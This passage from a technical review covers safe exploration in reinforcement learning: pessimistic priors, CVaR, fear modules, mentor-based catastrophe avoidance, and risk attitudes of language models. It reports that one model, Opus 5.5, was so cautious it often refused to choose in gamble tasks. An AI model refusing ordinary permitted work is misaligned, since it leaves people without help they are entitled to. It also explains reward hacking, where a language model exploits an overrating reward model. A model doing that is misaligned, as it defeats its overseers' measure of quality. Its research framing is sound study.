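Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. If the agent's collection of models is broad enough, then for any such event it includes a copy of the true world in which all reward stops forever once the event occurs. Until then the copy makes the same predictions as the true model, so no amount of safe experience counts against it. If β is high enough to keep the copy in the set, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent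 never causes the event for the first time by itself is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the copy's probability as a fraction of w.

The guarantee can require a β very close to 1. If w and c are both one in a thousand, 99% confidence requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first to give the agent evidence for the true model. If this raised w to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

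The theorem also covers good events. A sufficiently pessimistic agent won't be the first to cause a disaster, but it also won't make a discovery unless the mentor does so first. No one can run the agent in a complicated world, because updating so many models takes too much computation. Cohen and Hutter say it is tractable only with a very simple collection of models, and their results about its rewards don't show how long it takes to match the mentor.

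Robust MDPs apply the same principle to a more manageable problem. The designer specifies a set P of plausible transition probabilities, often a confidence region around estimates from data. Mahajan and Seymour define the value of a state s as

V*(s) = max over π of min over p in P of V(s; π, p)

For example, if 3 of the first 100 boxes are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the hazard extends to about 8.5%. A robust agent assumes the hazard is 8.5%, values opening a box at about −0.8 and refuses. If 30 of 1,000 are harmful, the upper limit is only about 4.3%, and opening a box is worth 0.1 even in the worst case.

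Cohen and Hutter object that this approach needs reasonably good estimates for every state, including the disasters the agent is supposed to avoid, and that the agent can get those estimates only by visiting the states. They also cite experiments by Gaskett, who found in 2003 that extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good.

### Pessimism about a reward model

Pessimism has been easier to apply to language models, where the uncertainty is about how good an answer is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. The language model can learn to produce bad answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, which researchers call reward hacking.

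The same thing happens when a language model writes many answers and the reward model picks one. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reduced the problem by lowering the scores of unusual answers. They trained a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network's prediction error is larger for unusual answers, so the corrected score is

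reward − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the same form of rule as the safety threshold in Schulz and colleagues' number-picking game, which subtracted three times the uncertainty from the expected score.

Yu and colleagues tested the rule on a small language model with 3 billion parameters. The reward model alone picked a correct answer 71.5% of the time when it chose from 512 answers to each school mathematics problem. It had reached 79.3% with fewer answers, which gave it fewer chances to make a mistake. Adding the penalty raised accuracy at 512 answers to 81.1%.

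However, most of this gain did not require the reward model, since choosing the most typical answer gave 80.3%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks unlike those the small network had trained on, choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1%, the corrected score 11.0%, and the reward model alone 1.7%. The experiment shows that pessimism can limit the damage from a bad reward model, but ignoring the reward model worked best on those tasks. The small network also stops learning after training, so it keeps penalizing an unusual kind of answer however often that kind turns out to be right.

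Other methods use several reward models and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived a single formula that covers several of these rules:

corrected reward = −β × log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here r is the uncertain reward, and β controls how pessimistic the correction is. If three reward models score an answer 8, 8 and 2, a very large β gives the average, 6, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score, 2. At β = 4 the corrected reward is about 4.9. The common rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average approximates this formula and gives 5 here.

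Economists use the same formula for a risk-averse agent that knows the odds but values each extra unit of reward less than the last. As with the mice, a designer could describe the resulting caution as either pessimism or risk aversion.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model itself pessimistic. It trains the language model to raise its score and the reward model to lower that score, so that overestimates are harder to exploit.

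### CVaR for an agent that is still learning

In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) applied precommitted conditional value at risk (CVaR), which scores a policy by its average total return in the worst fraction of outcomes, to a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). Their aim was for a learning agent to guard against both its own uncertainty about the environment (epistemic) and the environment's randomness (aleatoric).

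The agent treats the reweighting of probabilities in CVaR as a game against an adversary, which may multiply the probability of any complete course of events by at most 1/α. With α at 0.25 the limit is 4, which the adversary would use up by doubling both the probability that the boxes are of a dangerous make and the chance that a box of that make does harm. The agent searches for the plan that does best against this adversary by simulating many possible futures and concentrating on the promising ones.

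The game tracks α in much the same way as the method that Hau and colleagues later proved can miss the best plan, so even a perfect solution to the game may not achieve the highest possible CVaR.

Rigter and colleagues first tested the agent on a betting game. The agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. Its prior for the chance of winning is Beta(10/11, 1/11), which has a mean of 91% but is so weak that a single loss lowers the estimate to 45%. With α at 0.03, the agent finished with an average of 10, which means it hardly bet at all. A risk-neutral agent averaged 59 but lost everything in the worst 3% of games.

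With α at 0.2, the agent averaged 20.1 in its worst fifth of games, compared with 17.1 for the risk-neutral agent, a gap of only about two standard errors. A more exhaustive method reached 20.8, but took nearly two and a half hours to compute its plan, while Rigter and colleagues' search took 79 seconds per game.

The test also showed why the agent needs to account for its uncertainty about the odds. A simpler CVaR agent treated the 91% as known. It put the chance of losing the first two bets at 1 in 121, but under the prior the chance is about 1 in 20, because one loss makes another much more likely. With α at 0.03, this agent lost everything in its worst 3% of games, the outcomes it was trying to avoid.

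In the second test, a simulated car had at most ten moves to cross a road network with unknown travel times. It scored 80 for arriving, minus the time taken. The agents' average scores over 2,000 trips were:

| Agent | Worst 3% of trips | Worst 20% of trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| α = 0.2 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| α = 0.03 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

The agent with α at 0.03 did much better on its worst trips, but its average score was about 40% lower. It also needed over four minutes of computation per trip, compared with 74 seconds for the risk-neutral agent. Both tests are small simulations, and Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales poorly to larger problems.

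A later paper, *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), applies CVaR only to the agent's beliefs about transition probabilities. The penalty for uncertainty then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so this kind of risk aversion fades with experience, as a pessimistic prior does.

Researchers have also trained language models to maximise the CVaR of the reward instead of its average, as described in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026). With α at 0.1, only about one in ten responses counts towards the objective, so the model has less to learn from. Mahajan and Seymour cite a proof that risk-sensitive agents in general face a similar trade-off between caution and the amount of experience they need.

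CVaR training does not solve reward hacking, because a bad answer that the reward model overrates will not be among the lowest-scoring tenth. CVaR reduces the number of bad answers that receive low scores, while a pessimistic reward estimate guards against those that the reward model overrates.

### Fear as a separate module

In 2017, Elfwing and Seymour proposed MaxPain, an algorithm that learns the values of rewards and punishments separately. Mahajan and Seymour describe how Wang and colleagues extended it for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which had to navigate mazes. Learning to avoid pain early on helped the robot reach its goals later.

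An agent that learns from punishment separately still has to get hurt to learn. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) designed an agent that learns fear from examples, as a child might learn from a parent's warning. They tested it in a simulated street scene where death ends the episode but carries no penalty, so an ordinary learner gets no signal that it did anything wrong.

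The agent's fear module receives 38 short image sequences that lead towards death and 38 that do not. It compares the agent's last few views with these examples. If the resemblance to the dangerous sequences exceeds a threshold, it subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. The lower the threshold, the slighter the resemblance that triggers the penalty.

Episodes could last up to 150 steps. They averaged 115 steps with a standard learning algorithm and no fear module. With a fear module, they averaged 129 steps at a threshold of 0.25, 135 at 0.6 and 108 at 0.95. An earlier fear module, which compared single images rather than sequences, shortened episodes to 61 steps. It penalised the agent by about 0.5 per step almost regardless of the agent's actions, and dying was the quickest way to stop the penalty.

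The agents that lived longer earned almost no reward for the task, averaging about 0.001 or less, while a method that started from a known optimal policy scored 0.769. Sanchez and colleagues partly blame the underlying algorithm, which explores poorly and never found the goal when run without the fear module. The results, averaged over only five runs in a single simulated environment, show that the module can prolong an agent's life, but not that the agent can do anything useful at the same time.

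Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, had more success with a task. Four simulated robots searched a 24-by-36 grid for a radio beacon. Doorways usually led to a better signal, while some areas had no GPS, which made the robots less sure of their own positions. Each robot scored an action as

Q(s, a) + β × g(s, a)

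Here Q is the instrumental value. The Pavlovian term g is +|V| when the robot moves into a doorway from an area with a poor signal, −|V| when it moves into an area without GPS, and zero otherwise. V is the learned value of the robot's current position. The weight β stayed at 1 throughout, unlike the flexible weight in Pavlovian avoidance learning.

Shan and colleagues compared robots with and without the Pavlovian term, and with and without a planner that rehearsed remembered moves. Robots with both settled on an efficient search fastest, after about 200 of the 1,200 training episodes. They stayed well away from the area without GPS, while robots with only the planner moved along its edge. The Pavlovian robots also came to rely less on their planner, because avoiding unpredictable places made their simpler learning system more accurate.

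However, the comparison gives the Pavlovian robots an advantage. Both kinds of robot received the same rewards, which the designers set by hand at +8 for doorways and −8 for areas without GPS. But the formula for g already identifies which moves lead to these places, while the other robots have to learn this by trial and error. Some of the faster learning may come from that information rather than from having a separate system. The study shows learning curves and example paths but does not count collisions or entries into the areas without GPS, so we can't tell how much safer the Pavlovian robots were.

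### Do language models inherit human caution?

Language models might be risk-averse without anyone designing them to be, because they learn from human writing. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) proposes that models develop lasting risk preferences from accounts of human decisions and from human feedback in training.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 language models with those of 360 people in the United States. Each model and person chose between pairs of gambles, sometimes seeing the stated odds and sometimes a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes.

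The models fell into two groups. The choices of reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with those of an agent that maximises its average payoff. For conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, the correlations were below 0.5, and the order and wording of the options affected their choices more. Neither group's choices closely matched people's. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with human choices, at 0.42.

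The human writing that models learn from can't alone explain the difference between the groups. The reasoning and conversational versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B began as the same network, trained on the same text, but only the version later trained for reasoning behaved like a payoff maximiser. Other pairs of open models differed in the same way, so later training seems able to override whatever attitude to risk a model picks up from text.

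People's own attitudes to risk also depended on how they saw the gambles. In the model Ge and colleagues fitted, people were extremely risk-averse when they read the odds but close to risk-neutral when they saw past outcomes. A language model that imitated people would therefore need to learn when they are cautious as well as how cautious they are. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, chosen to bring out human departures from payoff maximisation. Ge and colleagues also warn that the fitted parameters may not be identifiable, and several reached the limits of the allowed range.

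Newer models mostly continue the move towards risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. They then estimated the sure amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble. It was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, the last being the value their method gives for a risk-neutral agent. In CVaR terms, GPT-4.1 had an α of about 0.8, between the averages for the anxious patients and the healthy people in Charpentier and colleagues' study.

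Mikaelson and colleagues found that many of the newest models treat a choice as a purely numerical problem and largely ignore the stakes and any legal or moral constraints. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more risk-averse, and its caution depended more on the subject. It was also less consistent, since its estimate shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was so cautious that it often refused to choose.

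These gambles all had even odds, so they don't show how a model would treat a small chance of disaster. Mikaelson and colleagues also caution that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts as an agent. But the contrast between Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 suggests that more capable models don't automatically become risk-neutral. Both companies presumably trained their models on much of the same human writing, so the difference probably comes from what each company did afterwards.

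## Which design protects an agent from a mistake it cannot undo?

The simulated agents that Sanchez and colleagues trained died many times, and a new episode began after each death. A real robot may not get another attempt. Simulations provide little evidence about that situation, so the case for each design relies mostly on proofs, arithmetic and argument.

### What to optimise and how to explore

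Mahajan and Seymour use García and Fernández's distinction between two ways to make a learning agent safe. Engineers can change what the agent optimises, for example by replacing its average return with CVaR or its worst-case return, or they can keep the goal and change how the agent explores, using built-in fears, a teacher's demonstrations or a preference for predictable places.

CVaR changes what the agent optimises, and Pavlovian avoidance changes how it explores. Pessimism changes exploration if the agent starts with low expectations of unfamiliar things and then revises them, but it changes the objective if the agent always plans for the worst plausible world.

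In their earlier paper, Mahajan and colleagues called CVaR the correct solution to the wrong problem, because it maximises only the lower tail of outcomes, and Pavlovian bias the wrong solution to the correct problem. The review describes CVaR more mildly, as a correct solution to an "approximate problem". The distinction comes from *Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry*, which traces bad decisions to how people frame a problem, how they solve it, or the experience they have had. Meacham and Bergstrom's frightened foxes belong in the last group, because they solved the right problem correctly but had unlucky evidence.

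### Is it wrong to mind the worst outcomes?

Whether CVaR is the wrong objective depends on the agent's task. *Computational Psychiatry for Computers* describes that task as maximising long-term survival in a changing, partly known environment full of threats. By that standard, average reward per act can also be the wrong objective.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance that somebody destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always goes through the crowd will eventually be destroyed.

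If the robot has 23 or more deliveries to make, the safe route also has the higher expected total, so even a risk-neutral robot that counts its lost future earnings will choose it.

Averages can also be misleading when gains and losses multiply. In a second example from Baumann and colleagues, an agent bets all its wealth on each of a series of coin tosses. Heads adds 50% to its wealth and tails removes 40%. Its expected wealth grows by 5% per toss, but its most likely wealth shrinks by about 5% per toss. A few extremely lucky runs raise the average, while almost every agent ends up close to zero. An agent that maximised its long-run growth rate would bet only a quarter of its wealth each time. *Beyond expected value* (2025) proposes an objective that combines this growth rate with the ordinary expected return. Baumann and colleagues note that such methods have so far worked only in fairly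 simple environments.

It is reasonable to give bad outcomes extra weight when losses compound or ruin is permanent, but CVaR gives the same extra weight to losses that the agent could easily recover from. Suppose an agent can open 1,000 boxes, each with the labelled 1-in-40 chance of harm. Opening them all would earn 475 on average, with less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of an overall loss. An agent that applies CVaR to each box separately, with α at 0.25, would refuse them all.

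Mahajan and Seymour suggest treating the two kinds of harm differently. Some harms may be exchangeable for reward, while others, such as severe tissue damage, may work better as limits that no reward can override. A constrained MDP keeps harm separate in this way. It maximises the expected return subject to

expected total harm ≤ b

If the only harm is the robot's destruction, b is the chance of destruction that the designer will accept. If b is 0.05, the robot can use the direct route at most five times.

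The other half of the claim, that Pavlovian bias solves the right problem, also needs qualifying. A reviewer of Mahajan and colleagues' paper objected that a large enough reward would still lead the agent to its death, so the model limits accumulated pain but not sudden destruction. Mahajan and colleagues replied that the agent's separate fear memory protects it "up to a point". In the box example with ω at 0.5, raising the prize from 1 to 1.3 is enough to outweigh the fear.

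### A hazard missing from the model

If an agent has seen 1,000 harmless boxes and estimates the hazard as the fraction that did harm, its estimate is zero. Chow, Tamar and colleagues showed in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) that the way CVaR reweights probabilities offers some protection against errors in a model. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases a training method on this property.

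But a probability of zero multiplied by 1/α is still zero. In the formal definition in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024), the reweighted model can give probability only to events that have a nonzero probability in the original model. The agent therefore values opening the next box at 1, however low its α. This follows from the definition of CVaR, so more training with the same model wouldn't help.

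Several robust planning methods have the same flaw. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) recommends the Wasserstein distance as a remedy. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If harmful and harmless boxes are a distance of 1 apart, a budget of 0.05 lets the agent consider a world in which 5% of boxes do harm, even if it has never seen a harmful box. In that world, opening a box has an expected value of 1 − 21 × 0.05 = −0.05, so the agent refuses to open it. Someone still has to include harm among the possible outcomes and choose the budget.

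A suitable prior also solves the problem. After 1,000 safe boxes, an agent that started with a Beta(1, 9) prior still puts the hazard at about 1 in 1,000, so CVaR has a nonzero probability to multiply. However, this prior covers only harm from boxes. An agent needs something like Cohen and Hutter's broad collection of possible worlds to cover harms nobody has named.

A built-in reflex doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of how likely harm is. A robot built to back away from heat will do so even if its model assigns fire zero probability, but the reflex won't protect it from a hazard that gives off no heat.

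### A state that nobody survives

Learned fear makes an agent more careful after it gets hurt, so it doesn't help if the first harmful box destroys the agent. Updating a prior from the agent's own accidents doesn't help either, nor does a higher learning rate for bad surprises.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes them in advance, so the agent cannot use a prior or a risk measure to choose between them and needs information from another source.

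Evolution gives animals some information about fatal mistakes, because a species can learn from the deaths of some members while others survive. Artificial agents could similarly learn from designers who know the dangers, from simulated deaths, or from other agents. Mahajan and Seymour note that watching someone else's mistake is far safer than making it.

An agent can also ask for help, but it may have to ask often. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it. The proof divides the world into many regions, and the agent can't learn anything about one region from the others, so it has to guess wherever it has never asked. Each wrong guess adds only a small chance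 of catastrophe, but there are enough of them to make one almost inevitable.

The result is much better if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent can then follow its best guess and ask for help whenever it hasn't seen a similar example of the action it is considering. Over time, its extra risk of catastrophe and the rate at which it asks for help both fall to zero.

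In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues extended this guarantee to agents that also have to earn reward, but it takes effect slowly. If ten numbers describe each situation, the limit on requests grows roughly as T^(21/22), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, that allows over 500,000 requests in the first million steps. The guarantee also requires the agent to judge perfectly how similar two situations are, which no current method can do.

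In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) removed the mentor and gave the agent the safe option of doing nothing. The agent can gain at most 1 by acting but can lose any amount. Their algorithm never acts in very unfamiliar situations. In more familiar ones, it keeps acting until it has evidence of harm. Its average shortfall per step, compared with the best possible choices, goes to zero over time. They also proved that an agent that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss.

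The proof assumes that rewards change gradually from one situation to the next and that doing nothing is always safe. The second assumption is false for a car on a motorway. Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that their model contains no inescapable states, so it does not fully cover death.

Learned fear is more useful when danger comes with a survivable warning. Plaut and colleagues mention someone who becomes more careful about food after a serious but non-fatal case of food poisoning. Their model doesn't include this kind of learning, but a Pavlovian fear system does it well.

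### A small risk taken many times

A robot that takes a 1% risk on each of 200 trips has only a 13% chance of surviving them all, since 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.134. If the delivery robot applies CVaR to each trip separately, with α at 0.25, it treats the 1% risk as 4%, values the direct route at 86.4 and takes it every time. A risk-neutral robot that considers all 200 trips together expects about 7,700 points from the direct route and 16,000 from the safe one, so it chooses the safe route. In this example, the number of trips over which the robot measures its return matters more than how risk-averse it is.

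A discount factor can unintentionally shorten how far ahead an agent effectively looks. If a risk-neutral robot multiplies its earnings by 0.9 for each trip of delay, the direct route is worth 817 and the safe one 800, so it takes the direct route. With a factor of 0.95, it takes the safe route, which is now worth 1,600 compared with 1,497 for the direct one. The robot's survival may therefore depend on a number that engineers often choose for convenience. According to Baumann and colleagues, how to connect discounting with long-run survival remains an open question in reinforcement learning.

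An agent's risk of catastrophe can fall with every act, but too slowly to protect it. Suppose the risk is 1 in 101 on the first act, 1 in 102 on the second, and so on. The agent's chance of surviving 900 acts is then 100/1,000, or 10%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. For this reason, Plaut and colleagues require the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe to approach zero, while some earlier work required only the average risk per step to do so.

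A pessimistic prior helps only if the agent also plans far enough ahead. An avoidance reflex doesn't add up risks across trips. A robot with such a reflex either avoids crowds on every trip or takes the same risk every time, depending on how strongly crowds trigger withdrawal.

### A danger that appears late

Long periods of safety weaken most forms of caution. After 990 safe boxes, an agent with a Beta(1, 9) prior estimates the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000. Suppose one box in five then becomes harmful. If the agent looks one box ahead and treats all its experience as equally relevant, it will open about 300 more boxes before it stops and lose about 980, nearly everything it had earned.

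Setting α at 0.25 cuts this to about 60 boxes. The agent is still as risk-averse as before, but it now assigns the hazard such a low probability that multiplying it by four makes little difference at first. Forgetting old evidence helps more. If the agent counts only its prior and the last 30 boxes it opened, it stops after the first harmful one.

Pavlovian avoidance learning also reacts quickly. By this point the agent's fear has faded to almost nothing, but with a learning rate of 0.1, one harmful box lowers the instrumental value of opening from 1 to −1.1 and raises the Pavlovian value from 0 to 2. The surprise also gives fear more weight, so the agent immediately becomes reluctant to open another box. This quick reaction comes mostly from the constant learning rate, which keeps recent experience important and would have the same effect without a fear system.

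None of these agents avoids the first harmful box, so if that box is fatal, they all die. A built-in response that never fades would protect them, as long as the new danger has a cue that triggers it. Cohen and Hutter's design would also protect them, because an agent built that way never treats safe experience as evidence against the disasters it imagines. But permanent caution makes an agent keep avoiding something that has become safe. How animals unlearn such avoidance is one of Mahajan and Seymour's open questions.

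These calculations are model predictions, and there is little evidence about how real agents would cope with a danger that appears late. Mahajan and colleagues' jellyfish experiment didn't test this, because its outcomes only became more predictable. Liaw and Plaut's guarantee depends on situations continuing to come from the same distribution, so it doesn't apply if the world changes.

### What protection costs

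All of these designs give up some reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* implies that an agent can't generally be certain of finding the best policy if it refuses to try potentially fatal actions. Mahajan and Seymour also cite work showing that stricter limits on harm slow learning about reward.

Liaw and Plaut call the reward lost by doing nothing in unfamiliar situations the "price of caution". In a run of a million steps, their algorithm acts only within a distance of about 14 from the most familiar situation. If the fraction of situations beyond a distance r is 1/r, the algorithm does nothing on about 72,000 steps, including any on which acting would have been fine. It learns nothing from those steps, so it never corrects unnecessary caution.

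The designs also differ in how much they ask of the designer and the computer:

| Design | What someone has to choose | What the agent has to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic prior | The possible hazards, their probabilities, and how quickly evidence changes them | Updated beliefs, and plans that take them into account |
| CVaR | α, and the span over which to measure the return | The distribution of returns, or at least its lower tail |
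| Avoidance system | The cues, the responses, and the weight on fear | A few running averages |

Mahajan and Seymour conclude that methods like the avoidance system often need less computation, but can be biased and relatively inflexible. Bayesian methods can be the most demanding. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that these methods need a prior that includes the true world or something close to it, and a world simple enough for the agent to update its beliefs.

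Some mistakes in these choices are easier to notice than others. If α is too low, the agent will be timid in everyday situations, where its designers can see the problem and correct it. But a missing cue may not affect the agent's behaviour until the agent meets the hazard.

### Combining the designs

Since each design fails in different cases, combining them makes sense. CVaR can give more weight to a catastrophe only if the prior assigns it some probability, so it helps to use a prior that never reaches zero. Built-in responses can cover known fatal dangers, and a mentor can help with unfamiliar ones. Mahajan and Seymour suggest that the brain does something similar, with a Pavlovian fear system that loosely enforces a limit on pain while an instrumental system pursues reward.

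Only parts of this combination have much support. Rigter and colleagues tested CVaR with a Bayesian prior, but only in small simulations. The guarantees for agents with mentors are theoretical, and Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Mahajan and Seymour say the field still needs to develop benchmarks for safe exploration.

Combining designs can also make an agent far too cautious, because their effects multiply. A risk-neutral agent with a Beta(4, 36) prior needs to see 45 safe boxes before it will open one. If a designer also sets its α to 0.25, it needs to see 297. A fear system would raise the number further if the boxes resembled something that had hurt the agent before.

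This problem would be smaller if the agent asked for help when unsure instead of refusing. It could then be very cautious about acting alone and still learn which boxes are safe, if the mentor knows or can survive being wrong.
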